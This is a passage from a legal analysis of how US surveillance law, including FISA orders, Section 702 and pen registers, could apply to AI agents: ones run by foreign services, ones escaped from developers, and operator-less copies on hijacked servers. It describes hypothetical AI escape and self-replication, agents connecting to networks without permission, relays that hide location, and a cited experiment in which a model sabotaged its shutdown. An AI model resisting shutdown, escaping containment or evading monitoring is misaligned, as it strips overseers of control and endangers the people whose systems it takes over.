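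Courts also give some weight to what a list leaves out. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could seek certain patent reviews, partly because the Dictionary Act's definition of "person" does not mention the government. The case is only a rough guide to AI, because the Court also relied on an old presumption that "person" excludes the sovereign.

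*Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another of Thaler's cases, concerned the word "author", which Congress had not defined. The appeals court in Washington held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. It relied on other parts of the Copyright Act, which tie the length of copyright to the author's life and refer to the author's heirs and nationality. Reading FISA the same way would count somewhat against treating an AI as a person, because several of FISA's definitions of an agent of a foreign power require a person to act "knowingly", which is hard to prove of software.

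Most of these cases were about who could claim a benefit, such as a patent or a fee waiver, and *Mohamad* was about who had to pay damages. Surveillance gives its target no benefit, so a judge who would not let an AI hold a patent might still let the FBI watch one. But a broad reading of "person" would expand the government's power to collect the messages of the humans around the AI, and a cautious judge could reasonably want Congress to authorise that first.

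### Targeting the human or company behind the AI

The safest reading of present law is that an AI is a thing and that officials must target whoever is behind it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, responsibility usually falls on a legal subject, such as the manufacturer of a car or the owner of a dog. A surveillance lawyer can likewise look for the subject behind the AI. In Case A, the target is the foreign intelligence service and the AI's accounts and servers are facilities it uses, so the judge does not have to decide what an AI is.

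This works less well in Case B, where a model escapes from an American developer. The company's staff may know no more than the victims about where the copies have gone. An order aimed at the company would capture its employees' private messages but could miss the AI's traffic altogether.

In Case C there is nobody to target. Early in the investigation, officials can honestly tell a judge that an unknown person may be directing the intruder, and a wiretap application does not have to name its suspect. But officials swear to the facts in the application, so that statement becomes harder to make as they find more evidence that no human is involved.

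Even when a human is responsible for an AI's actions, the link between them may be hard to trace. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who accepts an AI's offer to improve a slow internet connection. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When FBI agents visit three months later, some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues add that people who build or use AI agents have a reason to obscure such links, since they could be held liable if the links were clear.

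### Treating the AI as an "entity"

If FISA's word "entity" covered an AI, officials would not need to find a human. The text gives this reading some support. FISA does not require a group or an entity to have legal status, and it could hardly do so, because terrorist cells have none. Such a target can act as a unit, and an AI can too. The label would not give the AI much protection. As an "aggrieved person", it could challenge the use of evidence in court, but an AI without an operator is unlikely to have a lawyer to bring the challenge.

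The main objection is that everything else on the list is a human being or a body of human beings, and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it. Elsewhere in the Act, the U.S. Congress referred to an entity "not substantially composed of United States persons", which implies that entities consist of people. Most judges would probably take the phrase as evidence that Congress was thinking of organisations, though a lawyer might argue that an AI meets the description because it contains no Americans.

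*Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004) strengthens the objection. A lawyer sued over the Navy's sonar in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The Endangered Species Act lets any "person" sue and defines the word to include "any other private entity". The appeals court still held that the animals were not persons under the Act. The court thought the Constitution did not stop Congress from letting animals sue, but Congress would have to make that intention plain.

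The comparison with software is imperfect because the Endangered Species Act defines wildlife separately, as the thing it protects, whereas FISA has no separate category for computer programs. The case still shows that a court may refuse to extend "entity" beyond humans and their organisations, even when the text seems to allow it.

The argument that an AI is a person because it is an "entity" is therefore plausible under FISA but very weak under the Wiretap Act. Even if a FISA judge accepted it, the government would have to show that the AI was a foreign power or the agent of one.

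### Treating the AI as property or a facility

Officials may not need a person as the target if they treat the AI as property, or as a facility like a telephone line. Ordinary search warrants already work this way. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that police may search the premises of someone they do not suspect of a crime if they have probable cause to believe that evidence is there. An FBI agent can therefore apply for a warrant to search a host machine without knowing who or what controls the AI.

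Courts have also heard cases against objects for centuries. Alexander and colleagues mention *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". These *in rem* cases allow a court to decide what happens to property when the owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in the property. The court did not treat the wine as responsible for anything. Such cases may help the government take control of a server when nobody can find its owner, but they do not show that the government may intercept the server's traffic for months.

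Treating the AI as property doesn't supply everything the government needs to apply for continuing surveillance. A traditional FISA order requires both a target and a facility that the target uses. If the AI is the facility, the government still has to say who is using it. A wiretap application raises the same problem because the government must identify an individual's crime.

One FISA power does focus on property. It lets the Attorney General authorise agencies, without a court order, to collect technical intelligence from property or premises under the "open and exclusive control" of certain foreign powers. The surveillance must be unlikely to capture Americans' communications. The power could cover an AI on a server inside a foreign embassy, but not one running on hijacked machines or on servers a foreign service had secretly rented.

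The government probably could not avoid needing a FISA order by arguing that the AI is only property. The argument would rely on one part of FISA's definition of electronic surveillance, which concerns communications "to or from a person in the United States". Intercepting messages between two copies of an AI might fall outside that part if neither copy is a person. But the owner of the host machine is a person, and may count as the sender or recipient of whatever the machine transmits. The Wiretap Act also forbids unauthorised interception whether or not a person sent the message.

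### State laws that deny personhood to AI

At least three states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. In 2022 Idaho barred anyone from granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects or features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

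None of these laws determines what "person" means in FISA or the Wiretap Act. In *Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians v. Holyfield* (1989), the Supreme Court said that the meaning of a federal statute does not normally depend on state law unless Congress plainly indicates that it does. The state laws also have a different purpose from FISA's definition. They stop an AI, or a river, from claiming a person's rights, whereas FISA's definition mainly determines whom the government can watch. A lawyer could cite the state laws as evidence of how legislators ordinarily understand "person", though an opponent could reply that the states would not have needed to exclude AI if the ordinary meaning already did.

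State law could matter indirectly, because companies usually get their legal existence from a state. If someone forms a company and lets an AI run it, the company is a person under FISA even though the AI may not be.

### Whether an AI can be a US person

An AI fits none of the categories in FISA's definition of a US person. If it is a person, it must be a non-US person, even if engineers built it in San Francisco and it has run only on American servers. Some of FISA's definitions of an agent of a foreign power apply only to non-US persons and are easier to meet. The government could therefore need less evidence to surveil an American-made AI than to surveil a US person.

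The developer is often a US person. The legal research institute LawAI (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all American companies, among the organisations that announced serious containment failures in the summer of 2026. If an escaped model is still sending data to its developer or carrying the developer's files, surveillance under an order aimed at the AI will also collect information about the company. FISA's minimisation procedures would then apply.

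Those procedures protect "unconsenting" US persons, so the developer can remove much of the difficulty by agreeing to the collection. The developer cannot agree on behalf of its customers or the owners of the host machines. An agency that really wanted to read the developer's messages could also name the AI as its target to get around the stricter rules, so a judge should check whose information the agency is after.

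The AI's status might also change if humans worked with it. Suppose an AI paid a dozen Americans to rent servers and open bank accounts. The AI and the Americans might form an unincorporated association with a substantial number of American members, which would make the association a US person. The government would presumably answer that the Americans were hired helpers and that an AI cannot form an association with anyone.

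### Which copies one order would cover

A judge who accepts an AI as a surveillance target still needs to know what counts as part of that AI. A wiretap on a human suspect concerns one body, however many phones the suspect owns. Arbel and colleagues explain why software has no such boundary. One agent may start many copies of itself for a single job or work closely with models from other companies. Its developer may gradually replace its weights (the numbers that make up a model) and its instructions until little of the original remains. Many copies are also short-lived, so an order listing the copies running on Monday might cover none of those running on Tuesday.

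Under their own test, any collection of AI systems that pursues a coherent set of goals counts as one agent. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom the authorities cannot tell apart, so that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter her. But if each twin is satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly accept the punishment while Betty carries on, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. The article is about liability, but an investigator must similarly decide whether to treat several copies of an AI as one agent. If the copies share a plan, watching only one will reveal only part of the plan.

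A little evidence suggests that models respond to the existence of other copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, that tested whether models would let someone shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added a statement that the computer held the model's only copy, the models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. This evidence is suggestive at best, since models can react to changes in wording for many reasons.

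Goals are a poor basis for a surveillance order because nobody can reliably read them from a model's internal workings, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. An applicant would do better to define the target by something investigators can observe. One option is the digital fingerprint of the model's file, but if the model is openly available, thousands of people may be running the same file for innocent purposes. A better option is to cover the copies that take instructions from a particular control server, because this links each copy to the suspected activity. However, a copy that stops taking instructions falls outside the order, and the agency would have to apply again.

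The statutes help a little with the drafting, because FISA's definition of "person" includes a "group" and the Dictionary Act allows a singular word to apply to several persons or things. Neither rule establishes which copies belong together, so the evidence in each application would have to show that.

### Legal duties, legal identity and AI-run companies

Several scholars want to change AI's legal status, mostly for reasons unrelated to surveillance. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without rights. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it. They argue that rights and duties can exist separately, citing young children, who have many rights and few duties.

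One obvious objection to giving an AI legal duties is that it is a tool, and nobody blames the knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could detect a coming murder and fold itself away, it would be reasonable to give it a duty to do so. They insist that developers and users would remain accountable and be obliged to ensure that their agents follow the law.

Duties of this kind could help the FBI in Case C, because the AI's own breach of the law could justify keeping the file open after investigators had ruled out every human suspect. The FBI still could not get a wiretap unless Congress also changed the word "individual".

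Alexander and colleagues distinguish two easily confused kinds of legal personhood. The first belongs to fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish. The second belongs to human beings, who exist whether or not the law acknowledges them. The United Nations uses the term "legal identity" for official recognition of this second kind, which normally brings basic rights, including due process and freedom from slavery. They argue that the law may become incoherent if it keeps treating every future AI as an object.

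The government could watch an AI with fictional personhood on much the same terms as it watches a company. But an AI with legal identity might have its own privacy rights, in which case the government would have to justify intruding on the AI as well as on the humans around it.

The "A-corp" that Arbel and colleagues propose belongs to the fictional kind. It is a company run by AIs but owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs running it would have good reason to keep out any AI with different goals, which might waste or steal the company's money and computing power. Each company would therefore tend to correspond to a single set of goals, which would ease the counting problem.

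Registering an AI as an A-corp would give an investigator the name of an owner and a clear target. But an A-corp incorporated in the United States would presumably be a US person, with stronger protection under FISA than the AI has today. An escaped model would also have no reason to register. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and suggest making A-corp status a condition of access to American markets and computing power. That could constrain an AI that needs to rent servers, but the copies in Case C already run on hijacked machines.

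## Applying for a foreign intelligence order inside the United States

Even if a judge accepted that an AI is an "entity", and so a person under FISA, the government would still need to show probable cause that the AI is a foreign power or an agent of one. That test matters more now that Section 702 has been repealed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that once the court's existing authorisations under that section expire, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target.

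### What the application contains

A federal officer, often from the FBI, writes the application and swears to it. The Attorney General, the Deputy Attorney General or, if designated, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division must approve it before it goes to the FISA Court. The officer names the target or, if its name is unknown, describes it. In *United States v. Weissman* (2006), Judge Ellis quoted an earlier case that treats "vague identification of the persons to be surveilled" as a possible reason to show a defendant the application, which is normally secret. A defendant could seek disclosure on that ground if the application described the target as "all copies" of a popular model.

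The officer then sets out facts to support the belief that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each facility or place the government wants to monitor, such as an email account or a server. The target does not have to own the facility, which helps the government when an AI is working through a stranger's machine. To copy files stored on the machine, the government can apply for a FISA physical search order. For that order too, it is enough that a foreign power or its agent uses the property, even if someone else owns it.

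The application must also include facts that weaken the government's case, such as evidence that no government is directing the AI. If the officer relies on a press report, the application must identify its author and publisher, give corroborating information and explain how investigators obtained it.

Next, a senior official, such as the National Security Adviser, must certify that the government is seeking foreign intelligence information, that getting it is a significant purpose of the surveillance, and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The last point would be hard to certify in Case B, where a model has escaped from an American developer, if the developer is willing to hand over its logs.

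The judge decides whether there is probable cause and may consider the target's past activities. The judge reviews the certification much more lightly, asking whether it is clearly wrong if the target is a US person and otherwise checking only that the application includes it. The court's presiding judge must also appoint at least one lawyer to look for weaknesses in any application against a US person. An AI cannot be a US person, so an application targeting one would not get this extra review. The court can still appoint an outside adviser or refer a legal question to the FISA Court of Review, and a first application against a piece of software would be a good time to do both.

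An order against a US person lasts up to 90 days. An order against a foreign power, or against an agent of one who is not a US person, can last a year. Under either order, investigators must follow the minimisation procedures that the judge approved, but courts allow them some latitude. Ellis accepted that investigators watching a clandestine group may need to record everything, because a remark that sounds harmless may turn out to be coded. Investigators would probably make the same argument when copies of an AI exchange data that no human can readily interpret. They would then also collect more of the host machine owners' communications.

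An AI that keeps changing servers creates another difficulty. If the government does not know in advance which facilities the target will use, the order need not specify them, and the applicant normally has ten days to tell the court about each new one. But the FBI usually needs help from the company that runs the facility. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains that the power to compel help from companies the order does not name expired on 15 March 2020, except for older investigations and offences. In a new case, the FBI might therefore have to return to the court whenever the AI moved to another hosting company. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion moved their infrastructure in this way.

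### Whether facts about an AI are foreign intelligence information

The U.S. Congress defined foreign intelligence information partly by listing threats. Information qualifies if it relates to the country's ability to protect itself against:

- an actual or potential attack, or another grave hostile act, by a foreign power or its agent;
- sabotage or international terrorism by a foreign power or its agent, or the spread of weapons of mass destruction across borders by either of them;
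- clandestine intelligence activities by a foreign power's intelligence service or network, or by its agent; or
- the international production, distribution or financing of drugs that drive overdose deaths.

Information "with respect to a foreign power or foreign territory" also qualifies if it relates to national defence, national security or the conduct of foreign affairs. If it concerns a US person, it must be necessary for one of these purposes.

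An AI with no sponsor does not fit the entries on attacks, sabotage or spying, because each requires a foreign power or its agent. The entry on drugs, which Congress added in 2024, has no such requirement. It shows that Congress can add a threat without linking it to a foreign power, though the entry itself does not help with an AI.

The words "foreign territory" are more useful. If some of the host machines in Case C are in Germany and Brazil, facts about the copies running on them are facts about foreign territory, and they relate to American security if the AI has been attacking American networks. The definition does not depend on who is responsible. The text does seem broad enough to cover information about almost any dangerous event abroad. One could object to that breadth, but a judge who only checks that the certification is present is unlikely to reject it on this ground. The argument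 would fail in Case B if the model had never left American servers.

An official could therefore probably certify that the government is seeking foreign intelligence in Case C. The application would still need to target a foreign power or an agent of one.

### The seven kinds of foreign power

The table lists FISA's seven kinds of foreign power and applies them to the three cases.

| Kind of foreign power | Case A: a foreign intelligence service's AI | Case B: an escaped American model | Case C: copies with no operator |
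|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government or any component of it | Fits, because the service is part of a government | No government is involved | No government is involved |
| A faction of a foreign nation, not substantially composed of US persons | Fits only if a faction runs the AI | No faction is involved | Software is not a national faction |
| An entity that a foreign government openly acknowledges it directs and controls | Could fit a state-owned company that runs the AI | The developer is a private American company | Nobody directs the copies |
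| A group engaged in international terrorism or preparing for it | Fits only if the operation is terrorist | An ordinary intrusion is not terrorism | Possible if the copies are a "group" and endanger life in order to coerce |
| A foreign-based political organisation, not substantially composed of US persons | Not needed | The developer is not a political organisation | The copies are not a political organisation |
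| An entity that a foreign government directs and controls | Could fit a front company | No foreign government directs the developer | Nobody directs the copies |
| An entity, not substantially composed of US persons, that engages in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction | Fits only if weapons are involved | No weapons are involved | Possible if the AI is an "entity" and helps such weapons to spread |

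Case A is the easiest because the government can target the intelligence service itself and does not have to prove what the AI knows or intends. Showing who runs the AI is the hard part, but probable cause requires only a fair probability that the service does. If the service hired a private company to do the work, the government must show that the foreign state both directs and controls that company.

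An order obtained in Case A might remain useful for a while after the service lost control of its AI. The order can run for a year, and the judge may consider past activities when the government applies to renew it. But the officer would have to disclose the loss of control in the renewal application, and the servers the AI had found for itself would no longer be facilities that a foreign power was using.

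In Case B, the government might have a basis for an order before anyone identifies the model. If the model used tools and servers that a foreign intelligence service had used before, a judge could reasonably find probable cause against the service. That basis would disappear once investigators traced the model to an accident at an American company.

For Case C, terrorism is the most promising category. A terrorist group is itself a foreign power, so the government does not need to find a state behind it. The group does not need a foreign base either. The drafters of the 1978 Act considered requiring one but decided against it because such groups often have no identifiable base. FISA's definition of international terrorism closely resembles the one in the FBI's guidelines, so most versions of Case C fall short because they lack violence or danger to life for the purpose of coercion.

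FISA does not define "group", but a 2003 oversight report by members of the Senate Judiciary Committee argued that a group is any two or more persons, whether or not anyone has identified them. A hundred copies of an AI could be a group if each copy were a person, but not if all hundred counted as one agent because they shared the same goals, as Arbel and colleagues propose for liability. A government lawyer might therefore want to count the copies separately here, even though treating them as one target would simplify the rest of the order.

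### Agents of a foreign power

Several of FISA's definitions of an agent apply only to people who are not US persons. The others apply to anyone and usually require proof that the person acted "knowingly". The table lists the main definitions still in force.

| What the agent does | Who can be one | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in the United States as an officer or employee of a foreign power, or as a member of a terrorist group | Non-US persons | Fits the service's officers | No foreign power | Fits only if the copies are members of a terrorist group |
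| Acts for a foreign power that spies in the United States, in circumstances suggesting that the agent may do so too | Non-US persons | Fits the officers, and perhaps the AI if it is a person | No foreign power | No foreign power |
| Engages in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction | Non-US persons | Fits only if weapons are involved | No weapons | Possible if the AI is a person and helps such weapons to spread |
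| Knowingly gathers intelligence in secret for a foreign power, in a way that may break the criminal law | Anyone | Fits the officers | No foreign power | No foreign power, and knowledge is hard to prove |
| Knowingly commits sabotage or international terrorism for a foreign power | Anyone | Fits officers who order such acts | No foreign power | No foreign power unless the copies are a terrorist group |
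| Knowingly uses a false identity for a foreign power in the United States | Anyone | Fits some officers and helpers | No foreign power | No foreign power, even if the AI creates fake profiles |
| Knowingly helps somebody to spy, or to commit sabotage or terrorism, for a foreign power | Anyone | Fits human accomplices | The staff did not knowingly help a foreign power | Helpers would have to know what they were assisting |

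In 2015 Congress made it easier to apply some of these definitions to people outside the country. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1801 (Definitions)*, an annotated copy of the statute, records that a foreign power's officers and employees can now qualify "irrespective of whether the person is inside the United States". The 2015 law also removed a requirement that the circumstances of a suspected spy's presence in the country point to spying. These changes help in Case A, because the officers will usually be abroad while their AI uses American servers.

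Suppose the copies in Case C steal plans for a new missile and store them on a hijacked computer. The theft is secret, probably criminal, and looks very much like espionage, but it isn't "for or on behalf of a foreign power" because the copies are working for nobody. If they later offered the plans to a foreign intelligence service, the government could target the service and watch the accounts it used for the purchase. It would be harder to determine whether the copies had become the service's agents.

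### The AIPAC ruling

The government's lawyers might look to the *Weissman* ruling for a looser reading of "agent". Prosecutors accused Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), of conspiring to obtain national defence information from officials and pass it to journalists, policy analysts and foreign officials. When the government sought to use evidence from FISA searches and surveillance, the two men argued that the FISA Court must have been wrong to find that the targets were agents of a foreign power.

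Ellis read the classified applications without the defence lawyers present and upheld the orders. The ruling relied on the definitions that cover people who knowingly gather intelligence for a foreign power, carry out other secret intelligence activities for one, or help someone else do so. The First Amendment protects lobbying but not violations of the Espionage Act, and Ellis found probable cause that the defendants had also committed such violations.

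The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, concluded in a commentary that the ruling had expanded the meaning of "agent", noting that the prosecution had conceded that the defendants were not acting for a foreign power. A former FBI official quoted in the commentary doubted that the government could now easily use FISA against ordinary reporters, but agreed that a person could be an agent "without having any actual connection with a foreign power whatsoever".

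This reading probably goes too far. Ellis quoted the words "for or on behalf of a foreign power" and never said the government could ignore them. A person can also be an agent by helping someone who works for a foreign power, and the classified applications may have contained evidence of such a link. The ruling also does not bind the FISA Court, because it is a trial judge's decision.

Even on the broad reading, the ruling would be of little help in Cases B and C. Ellis noted that Congress had added "knowingly" so that a helper "cannot be an unknowing dupe". A developer whose model escapes by accident has not knowingly helped anyone to spy. The ruling would be more useful if an employee had deliberately given the model to someone working for a foreign service. In Case C, a lawyer could cite the ruling if an AI stole defence secrets, but would still have to persuade the judge that the AI was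 a person and knew what it was doing.

### The Moussaoui case

In 2001, the FBI missed a chance to seek a FISA order because its staff could not identify a foreign power, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006). On 15 August, a flight school in Minnesota reported a student, Zacarias Moussaoui, to the FBI. He had paid thousands of dollars in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator although he had no pilot's licence. The Minneapolis office opened an intelligence investigation within half an hour. The next day, immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his permitted visit and took custody of his laptop, which he refused to let anyone search.

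The Minneapolis agents chose to seek a FISA order because they feared that failing to get a criminal warrant would make the FISA Court suspicious of their motives. At headquarters, an analyst read their 26-page report and asked, "Where's the foreign power?" French officials then reported that Moussaoui had recruited a man to fight in Chechnya, where the man had served under the rebel leader Ibn Khattab. The supervisor handling the request replied that the agents needed a "recognized" foreign power, meaning one the government had already presented to the FISA Court. He believed it had never presented the Chechen rebels. The analyst thought building the case for a new foreign power would take months.

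The agents tried to connect Moussaoui to al-Qaeda through Khattab, who had once fought alongside Osama bin Laden. Headquarters thought the link too weak, and the FBI never applied to the court. The FBI was still arranging to deport Moussaoui to France when the 11 September attacks took place. Later that day, agents got a criminal warrant to search the laptop.

The senators' report from the Judiciary Committee concluded that headquarters had misunderstood the law. FISA does not require the government to have recognised a terrorist group beforehand, as the FBI later conceded. The supervisor who handled the request testified that he had not known the legal standard was probable cause. FBI lawyers had heard only short oral briefings and had not read the Minneapolis report when they advised that the evidence was insufficient.

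An official who wanted an order against an AI could meet the same resistance, since the applications are secret and the official may have no precedent to cite. A lack of precedent does not legally bar an order. But the Minneapolis agents had a human suspect and at least a possible terrorist group, and a correct understanding of the law might have got them an order. In most versions of Case C, the facts would not meet FISA's definitions even if everyone at headquarters understood the law.

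### The "lone wolf" clause and weapons proliferators

Congress responded to the Moussaoui case in December 2004 by amending FISA so that a non-US person could count as an agent of a foreign power by engaging in international terrorism or preparing for it. The government no longer had to connect such a "lone wolf" to a group or a state. It still had to meet the other requirements, including probable cause that the target was using the facility it wanted to monitor.

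According to Liu, supporters of the change argued that terrorists increasingly organised or radicalised themselves, which made links to a known group harder to prove. Critics replied that the FBI could lawfully have searched Moussaoui's laptop under the existing rules. Senator Russ Feingold warned that FISA might become a substitute for some of the most important criminal laws.

The government seems to have had little need for the clause. The Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had not yet used the clause in an investigation, and the federal privacy oversight board, PCLOB, later reported that the government had never used it operationally. The clause expired on 15 March 2020, except for investigations already under way and offences that had already begun or occurred. Counsel Stack's copy of the law, which includes legislation from 2026, still lists the clause as terminated.

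Reviving the clause would help the government only slightly with an autonomous AI. The government would not have to argue that several copies form a "group" or prove that the target acted knowingly. But the AI would still have to count as a person and commit or prepare acts of international terrorism, which most versions of Case C do not involve.

Congress made a more lasting change in July 2008, when it extended FISA to people and entities involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction. Someone who is not a US person can now be an agent of a foreign power by engaging in the international proliferation of such weapons, or preparing to, without working for any foreign power. In an October 2020 letter, the Justice Department (2020) told two senators that the end of the lone wolf clause had left it unable to use FISA against terrorists and proliferators with no connection to a foreign power.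 The letter appears to be mistaken about proliferators, because the 2008 provision has no expiry date, as Liu points out, and remains in the statute.

This provision could cover a few especially dangerous forms of Case C. Suppose an AI with no operator helped people in several countries make and exchange a biological weapon. If the AI counted as a person, the government would not need to find a state behind it or prove that it understood what it was doing. Even if the AI did not count as a person, the government might be able to target the people it was helping, as long as they were not US persons.

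The provision does not cover harmful software in general, because the U.S. Congress limited weapons of mass destruction to certain explosive, incendiary and poison gas devices, and to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. An AI that spreads copies of itself is not such a weapon, even if it could shut down a hospital. FISA does not define "international proliferation", so lawyers could dispute whether giving one person a recipe for a weapon qualifies.

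### Surveillance without a court order

Section 1802 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General collect technical intelligence from a foreign power's premises without a court order. It also lets the government intercept communications on channels that foreign powers use only among themselves. An authorisation can last up to a year. The only foreign powers it can cover are foreign governments, factions of foreign nations, and entities that a government openly acknowledges it controls.

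The Attorney General must certify under oath that the surveillance meets these conditions and is not substantially likely to capture communications to which a US person is a party. The FISA Court receives the certification under seal, and the congressional intelligence committees receive the minimisation procedures. If agents capture such a communication, they must normally destroy it within 72 hours or get a court order to keep it.

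In Case A, the section could cover a private link between two offices of the foreign service running the AI. It would rarely cover the AI's own activity. An agent that breaks into American companies exchanges data with their computers, so the surveillance would likely capture communications to which an American company is a party. The same problem arises if the service runs its agent on an American developer's model, because the service's instructions pass through the developer's systems. The section does not help in Case B or C, where no foreign government is involved.

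### Orders for records

FISA orders for records are less intrusive, but they vary greatly in usefulness. In investigations opened since March 2020, the FBI can use FISA's business records power only to get records from common carriers such as airlines, hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. The Justice Department told the senators that the carriers covered do not include telecommunications companies. The FBI therefore could not use this power to get a cloud company's logs. Liu adds that the government must again give specific facts suggesting that the records concern a foreign power or its agent, which would exclude most versions of Cases B and C anyway.

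A pen register order is more promising. It lets agents record which addresses a server contacts and when, but not the content of the messages. The applicant certifies that the information is likely to be foreign intelligence and supplies a specific term, such as an account or address, on which to base the collection (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The judge does not have to find probable cause. In Case C, an official could therefore rely on the "foreign territory" part of the definition without showing that the AI is a foreign power or its agent. The main difficulty would arise if the host machine belonged to an American, because information about a US person generally qualifies only if it is relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. With the order, the FBI could map the servers that the copies use, but it would need separate authority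 to read what they send each other.

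## Collecting abroad after the lapse of Section 702

Some of the servers on such a map will probably be in other countries. Section 702 was easier to use against foreigners abroad than a traditional FISA order, because agencies did not have to link each target to a foreign power. Although the section lapsed on 12 June 2026, collection that the FISA Court approved before then can continue until March 2027. After that, the main way to watch an AI abroad without individual court orders will be to intercept its traffic outside the United States under Executive Order 12333.

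### How Section 702 worked

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted certifications to the FISA Court. Each certification covered a subject, such as international terrorism, and included procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. The judges could demand changes. Once they approved a certification, agencies could collect for up to a year, choosing individual targets without the court's approval. Each target had to be a non-US person reasonably believed to be abroad and likely to yield foreign intelligence on the certified subject.

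An analyst selected a target by an identifier, such as an email address or telephone number, and an American company handed over the communications under a government directive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the businesses that had to comply included telephone, email and cloud storage companies. In 2024 Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

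The government used Section 702 on a scale that individual orders could hardly match. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The office counted only three court orders under Section 702 in 2025.

Section 702's usefulness against an AI depends on whether an American company handles the AI's data. It would not reach a copy on a hijacked server in Munich that communicated only with a server in São Paulo, unless the copy opened an American email account or rented storage from an American cloud company. In Case A, where a foreign intelligence service runs the AI, the service might use an American developer's model. The developer would then hold the account through which the service's officers sent instructions, and would probably count as a provider because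 it processes data for the public.

Encryption can make a directive yield much less information. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that a provider can't decrypt messages when only the users hold the keys, though it still has account details and connection records. An AI could easily encrypt its files before storing them. The 2024 law also barred agencies from collecting messages that mention a target but are not to or from it, so the NSA could not collect all traffic mentioning the AI's control server. It would need an account or address that the AI itself was using.

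### Whether an AI could be a target

Section 702 authorised the targeting of "persons", so, like the rest of FISA, it raises the question of whether an AI is an "entity". In its 2014 report on the programme, the federal privacy board, PCLOB, described the definition of "person" as broad but not limitless. A foreign government or a terrorist group could be a target, but a whole foreign country could not. That suggests a target must be able to act as a unit, which an AI can do. However, earlier editions of ODNI's statistical report define a target as a person, group, foreign power or "entity composed of multiple individuals" that uses a given identifier. Software contains no individuals, so the agencies' definition counts against treating an AI as a target.

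Under Section 702, an NSA analyst would decide the question first, and government lawyers would then review the decision. A judge might not learn of the decision for months, if at all. An agency that wanted a secure legal basis would do better to tell the court before collecting anything.

The agency might also avoid the question by targeting a human or a company. Section 702 required only that the agency expect to get foreign intelligence from the collection, not that the target had done anything wrong. If a copy of the AI were using a German company's American cloud account, the NSA could name the company as the target and collect the AI's messages along with the company's own. As Brookings notes, the prevailing view is that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners whom the government targets abroad. This is probably the best argument for using Section 702 in Case C, where copies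 run without an operator, although it means spying on a victim and works only if the court has approved a suitable subject.

### Where software is located

Section 702 prohibited agencies from targeting anyone they knew to be in the United States, and from intentionally collecting a message if they knew that the sender and every recipient were there. This location test suits a human target, who can be in only one country at a time.

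Suppose copies of an AI are running in Germany, Brazil and Ohio. If they are a single target, that target is both abroad and in the United States, and the NSA's knowledge of the Ohio copy might rule out collection on all three. If each copy is a separate target, the NSA can collect on the German and Brazilian copies but not on the one in Ohio. It may also collect what the German copy sends to Ohio, because one end of the communication is abroad, but not messages between two copies in Ohio.

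The second reading is more workable and resembles how agencies treat organisations. A terrorist group can have members in several countries, including the United States, so analysts check the location of whoever uses each account. For an AI, they would look for the machine running the copy that used the account. The location of the company that stored the account's data would not settle the question, since Section 702 existed largely to collect foreigners' messages from American companies.

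Finding that machine may be difficult. A relay like the one OpenAI's models used in July 2026 can make traffic from Ohio look as if it comes from Frankfurt. The law allowed for honest mistakes because it required only a reasonable belief that the target was abroad. Such a belief usually stays reasonable for days when the target is human, but a copy of an AI could move to another country between the analyst's check and the first message collected. The agency would need to repeat the check automatically and stop collecting from an account when the evidence indicated that its user was in the United States.

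Under a separate part of FISA that is still in force, an agency that discovers a foreign target has entered the United States can continue collecting for up to 72 hours while it seeks emergency approval from the Attorney General. It must first determine that stopping would pose a threat of death or serious injury. An AI attacking a hospital could meet that condition, but one that was only copying itself probably would not.

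Section 702 also barred agencies from targeting a foreigner abroad to watch a particular person in the United States. This matters most in Case B, where a model escapes from an American developer. The NSA could not target a German host company to read the developer's messages.

### The subjects the court has approved

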